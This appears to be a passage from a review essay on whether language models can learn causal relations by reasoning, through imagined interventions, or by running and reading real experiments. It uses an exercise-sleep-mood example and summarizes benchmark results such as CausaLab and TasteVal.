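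The method nevertheless raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1, a model that reasons before answering, from 34 to 93 on Corr2Cause. But the benchmark's correct answers follow from the listed correlations, so a model can reach them without an experiment. The repeated questions probably helped by making the model work through the implications of several graphs, much as Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's separate prompts did. Choosing between a chain and a fork would lower the score. If the program chose the chain and accepted the claim that A affects C, its answer would be wrong on Corr2Cause, because the claim fails in the fork.

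Roy and Parbhoo also built a larger benchmark with 7 to 24 variables. GLM-5.1 with their program was right 86% of the time, and a smaller model with supervised training was right 52% of the time. According to their description, the correct answer to every test question is "no". A program that always said "no" would then score 100%, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model can recognise a real cause. However, their table of statistics lists between 16% and 46% positive cases, depending on the number of variables.

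### Imagined and real interventions

Roy and Parbhoo defend their method by arguing that if the model is reliable enough, its answers "carry the same logical content as a physical experiment". The argument depends on that condition, and a model that could reliably predict the effects of interventions would already contain the knowledge that people run experiments to get.

An imagined intervention applies the do-operator to a causal model the reasoner already has. If we imagine making everyone exercise, the chain predicts that 74% of people will be in a good mood, and the fork predicts 50%. We can't learn from either calculation that we used the wrong causal model. In a real intervention, we change only the exercise, and people's actual sleep and moods determine the result. If we expected 37 of the 50 people to be in a good mood and found only 25, we would have to reject the chain.

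Imagined results do harm when a language model counts them as evidence. Suppose the model gives the chain and the fork even odds and imagines the trial with 50 people. It has to use one of the two to imagine the result. About 37 of the imaginary people will be in a good mood if it uses the chain, and about 25 if it uses the fork. If it then updates on that result as though the trial had taken place, it will become almost certain of whichever causal model it happened to use. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, with an invented result in place of an action.

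Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from Lombrozo's account. They argue that a language model can learn reliably from its own conclusions only if it also gets input from outside. Humans get this input from perception and from other people. A language model working alone uses the same network to produce an idea and to check it, so the idea and the check can contain the same mistake. The paper is theoretical, but it cites earlier experiments in which models sometimes got worse when they tried to correct themselves without feedback.

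Imagined interventions can still correct a reasoner in one way, by exposing a contradiction between two of its beliefs. Galileo's argument shows in this way that a certain theory of falling can't be right, but it doesn't show how fast a stone will fall.

Thinking can also show which experiment is worth running. If only the chain and the fork are possible, a trial that improves people's sleep can't distinguish them, because both predict that 80% will be in a good mood afterward. A trial that gets people to exercise can, because one predicts 74% and the other 50%. A language model can work this out by thinking, but somebody still has to run the trial and give it the result.

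## What changes when the model can run an experiment and read the result?

Suppose a model has to find out whether exercise improves people's mood, and its only data come from the survey, which fits both the chain (exercise improves sleep, which improves mood) and the fork (sleep affects both exercise and mood). What the model can learn from an experiment depends on which variables it can set and which results it can read.

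| What the model can do | What it sets | What comes back from outside | Where the lesson ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Its own later text | Nothing | The conversation |
| Reason and get a mark | Its final answer | Whether the answer matches the key | The weights |
| Reason and run code | A program and its input | The program's output | The conversation, and the weights if training follows |
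| Reason and act | Whether people exercise | Those people's moods | The conversation, and the weights if training follows |

The model can conclude by reasoning alone that a trial of exercise is worth running, but its odds on the chain don't change. The weights don't change in ordinary use either, so the next conversation starts without even this conclusion.

A mark on the model's answer can add new information, but only what the answer key contains. The model controlled only its answer, which didn't cause anyone to exercise. The mark also comes too late for the model to use it in planning another test.

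Code is harder to classify. The model could write a program that simulates 1,000 people, makes them all exercise and counts how many are in a good mood. This is a real intervention on a variable in a running program, and the count would be about 740. But the count is 740 because the model wrote the chain into the program. If it had written the fork, the count would have been about 500. The model could have worked out either figure itself with enough care, so running the program saves some arithmetic but adds no information about people.

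Running code gives the model new information when the program reads something outside the conversation. The original survey data would still fit both causal models, but results from someone else's randomised trial could show which one is right.

The model sets the variable that the question is about only in the last case. It could run the trial of 50 randomly chosen people itself, and if 37 of them were in a good mood, the odds on the chain would again be about 400 to 1.

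A model that can act may still run an unsound experiment. Suppose the fork is true and the model enrols only people who say they are well rested. Good sleepers are in a good mood 80% of the time, so about 40 of the 50 will be in a good mood whether or not they exercise. If the model reads this result as if it had chosen people at random, it will put the odds on the chain at about 9,000 to 1. It made people exercise but chose them by how well they had slept, much as the doctors used blood pressure to choose who got the imaginary drug.

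### What reaches the weights

Developers can also train a model on the transcripts of its experiments, which contain both tokens the model wrote and tokens a tool returned. They usually mask the tool's tokens, meaning they leave them out of the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that without masking, the model learns to predict a search engine's output as if it were the model's own choice. *AgentMath* (2025) masks a code interpreter's output for a similar reason.

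So if a model reads that 37 of 50 people were in a good mood, training doesn't push it to predict that sentence. The reward can still train the fact into the weights. If the chain is true in every training episode, a model that answers "yes" without running the trial is always right, so experimenting earns it no extra reward. If the chain is true in half of the episodes and the fork in the other half, an immediate answer is right only half the time, while a model that runs the trial on 50 people and reads the result correctly can be right about 96% of the time. In that case the model learns how to find out which one is true, but learns no particular fact about exercise.

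*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose interventions. At each step, the model proposed four, such as setting the variable X2 to 1.3. A program tried all four on a simulated system and measured how much each one improved a separate model of that system's equations. Training then made the best proposal more likely and the worst less likely. On a system of five variables, the median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method that chose the same number of experiments.

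The language model learned to direct 99.8% of its interventions at the direct causes of variables that have several causes, which is the recommended strategy in theory. So its weights encoded where to intervene, while the separate model stored the facts about the system. Cooper and Velasquez supplied the causal graph, so the language model didn't have to discover it. Their method also suits simulations better than laboratories, because it tries every proposed intervention before discarding three of them.

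Some developers do train models on the environment's responses. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a model learns to predict the state that follows each of its actions before any training on task rewards, which puts facts about the environment directly into the weights. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) reports that training on observations also changes how agents explore.

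### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue against the experimentation claim in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They contend that a model can learn how to experiment without ever having acted, as long as it can intervene when tested.

Their argument concerns a system of n variables in a causal graph without loops. An expert leaves records of its work on many such systems. In each, it first intervenes on every variable in turn and then uses what it found to pursue a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible:

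do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then the best actions for the goal.

The first part is a fixed list of interventions, so a learner that imitates the records can carry it out on a system it has never seen. Its context then contains the result of every intervention, and these results show what affects what. In the second part, the learner only has to draw the right conclusion from them. It may fail to learn how to do this, but nothing in principle prevents it.

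This doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the learner gets new interventional data during the test. It also avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, because this expert has no hidden knowledge. The expert learns by experimenting, and the results stay in the records, so an imitator can see everything the expert's later choices depended on.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument on a small network that learned only by imitation. Each system had five variables, A to E. D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the test systems it was on the main causal path to E. The network could make five exploratory interventions before it had to make E as large as possible, and it came close to the best possible score. Its choices also matched the optimal ones more often than four simpler rules, including rules based on correlations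 and a rule that repeated whichever intervention had given the highest value.

When the researchers replaced the interventions with plain observation, the network did much worse, though better than with no exploration. Its performance also depended on the variety in the records. The main experiment used 1,277 causal structures. With 428, the network still handled some new structures, but with 195 it mostly failed. In another version, only five of ten variables were relevant, and a cue marked which. The network learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and leave the others alone, even for combinations that never appeared in its training.

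They then tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. It played a game in which one property (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, but the model wasn't told which property. It could change one of three identical objects, for instance by turning a white square pink, and see whether choosing that object earned a reward. After three such experiments, it had to choose among three objects, each unusual in a different property.

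The prompt contained four complete games, in which the rewarded property was always one of the same two. The test rewarded the third property. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the new property, but only when the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably when they included both. It wrote its own explanation after each experiment and its own reasoning before the final choice. The game provided the three results, and the chain of thought turned them into a rule the model could use.

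Chinchilla's success depended heavily on its prompts. The researchers chose the best of ten prompts for each condition, and the expert in the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. When the expert instead stopped experimenting once it had found the rewarded property, Chinchilla did worse, especially if texture was the new property. In that case, the examples never showed more than one failed experiment.

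The model is long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The internet contains many records of experiments, often with explanations. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train by acting to develop more reliable strategies, and they don't claim that reading is as good as acting.

### Do models learn from the experiments they choose?

Access to data helps current models. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, asked models causal questions about invented systems. Claude Opus 5.5 got 49% right without data, 83% when it could request samples and interventions, and 86% when it could also write code to analyse them. The 49% figure comes from a larger set of questions. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from intervening rather than observing, because the models could request both kinds of data.

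*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) did separate them. A model received measurements of four to seven variables and had to draw the causal graph. In one condition, it could also set variables a limited number of times. The scores below are F1 scores for the graph's arrows, and an arrow pointing the wrong way counts as an error.

| | Observation only | With interventions |
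|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| Classical algorithm | 13.6 | 42.7 |

Random graphs, drawn without using any data, scored 23.6, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. The classical algorithm starts low because it leaves a link undirected when the observations don't determine its direction. Its improvement shows that the interventions provided useful information, which the language models mostly failed to use. When given statistical tools, the models ran more tests on the existing data and intervened less.

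These results are weak evidence about language models in general. Deb and colleagues used only eight systems at each of six levels of difficulty, and they present the results as a check on the benchmark. Newer models have also replaced the two models they tested.

In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), interventions did improve the graphs. A model studied records of imaginary crystals, adjusted the properties of one crystal and then predicted the frequency of another. With six variables and observation only, GPT-5.2 predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly, but its causal graphs scored only 0.47 out of 1. When it could also intervene, its graphs scored 0.80 and its predictions fell to 80%. A good forecast doesn't require the right causes, as the barometer shows. (The interventions were milder than Pearl's, since they shifted a property and left its other causes in place.)

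Giving the model good experiments didn't replace having it choose them. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini well-chosen interventions on four-variable systems, its predictions improved from 48% to 90%, but its causal graphs got worse.

People can also do badly with results they didn't ask for. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults a machine and four objects, some of which could switch it on. In the harder version, the machine needed two particular objects at once. Of the people who chose their own tests, 69% identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests. A third group proposed tests but then saw the outcomes of another person's, and only 12% of them succeeded. Planning didn't help them, perhaps because they treated the outcomes as results of the tests they had proposed.

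GPT-5 played the same game and found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 harder trials, while 34 of the 51 adults who chose their own tests did the same. GPT-5 needed about 10 tests in its successful trials. Successful adults needed 11 on average, and the best adults needed between 8 and 9. Samiei and colleagues say that language models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but they report no results for models that didn't choose their own.

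### Where investigations go wrong

Chen and colleagues also set a harder task, in which the model has to work out what to test. The output of a system such as a greenhouse has fallen, and the model has 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. The benchmark assigns the causal role of each control at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help much. To succeed, a model must identify the causes and recommend a remedy that recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

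The models failed at different stages. In 59% of cases, Opus 5.5 tested a control that acted on the cause while changing nothing else, but it did so in the helpful direction in only 44%. In some systems, a confounder reverses the correlation in the records, so a model that relies on the correlation turns the control down when it should turn it up. GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control in the right direction in 89% of cases, but half the time it never tried a remedy that worked, usually because it didn't find the right dose or a second control it needed. Overall, models that had tried a working remedy recommended it 95% of the time.

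Some models also lost earlier findings within a single conversation if they hadn't written them down, because at each turn they received only the latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its success rate rose from 41% to 56%.

These scores are less impressive when compared with that of a simple script, which ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the output and then tested them. The script found a working remedy in about 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither did well when the fault had two independent causes.

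The failures in *CausaLab* came more from stopping too soon. Models typically left about half of their interventions unused, whether they succeeded or not. Those that failed often settled on a causal model that contradicted their own data. Requiring GPT-5 mini to check its causal model against the data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%. A model can do this check by reasoning, without a new experiment, because the contradicting results are already in its context.

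### What reasoning adds to the choice of experiment

Reasoning also affects which experiment the model runs next. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) had models choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Thinking before each choice made them explore uncertain options more deliberately and lose less. But when the payoffs changed over time, even the thinking models almost never explored deliberately.

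The strongest evidence that models can choose experiments well comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems, such as how to train a model on better data. The model under test described each experiment, and a separate coding agent carried it out and reported back. An experiment might train a model on a chosen set of documents and return that model's score. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and up to 40 hours on one processor.

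Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but the model is more efficient across the whole range. Because Opus 5.5 had extensive training after pretraining, we can't tell from this result whether it learned to experiment by reading or by acting. The result does show that a language model can choose useful experiments on problems whose solutions aren't online.

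More reasoning between experiments seemed to help an earlier model, Opus 5.0, whose efficiency rose with the amount of reasoning it did. In one version, the model had to keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Under this rule, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result and decided in advance what would make it abandon an experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at its highest reasoning setting, although the uncertainty range included no improvement.

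A good enough prediction can make an experiment unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. The latest models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows, and closing the rest still required running the experiments.

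The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than chance variation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. This would be like treating 27 good moods out of 50 in the exercise trial as evidence that exercise works, even though the fork would produce at least that many about a third of the time.

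Models also depended on a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Without the rule, the model had to guess what the hidden test would measure and build its own version, usually from public data chosen to resemble the test.
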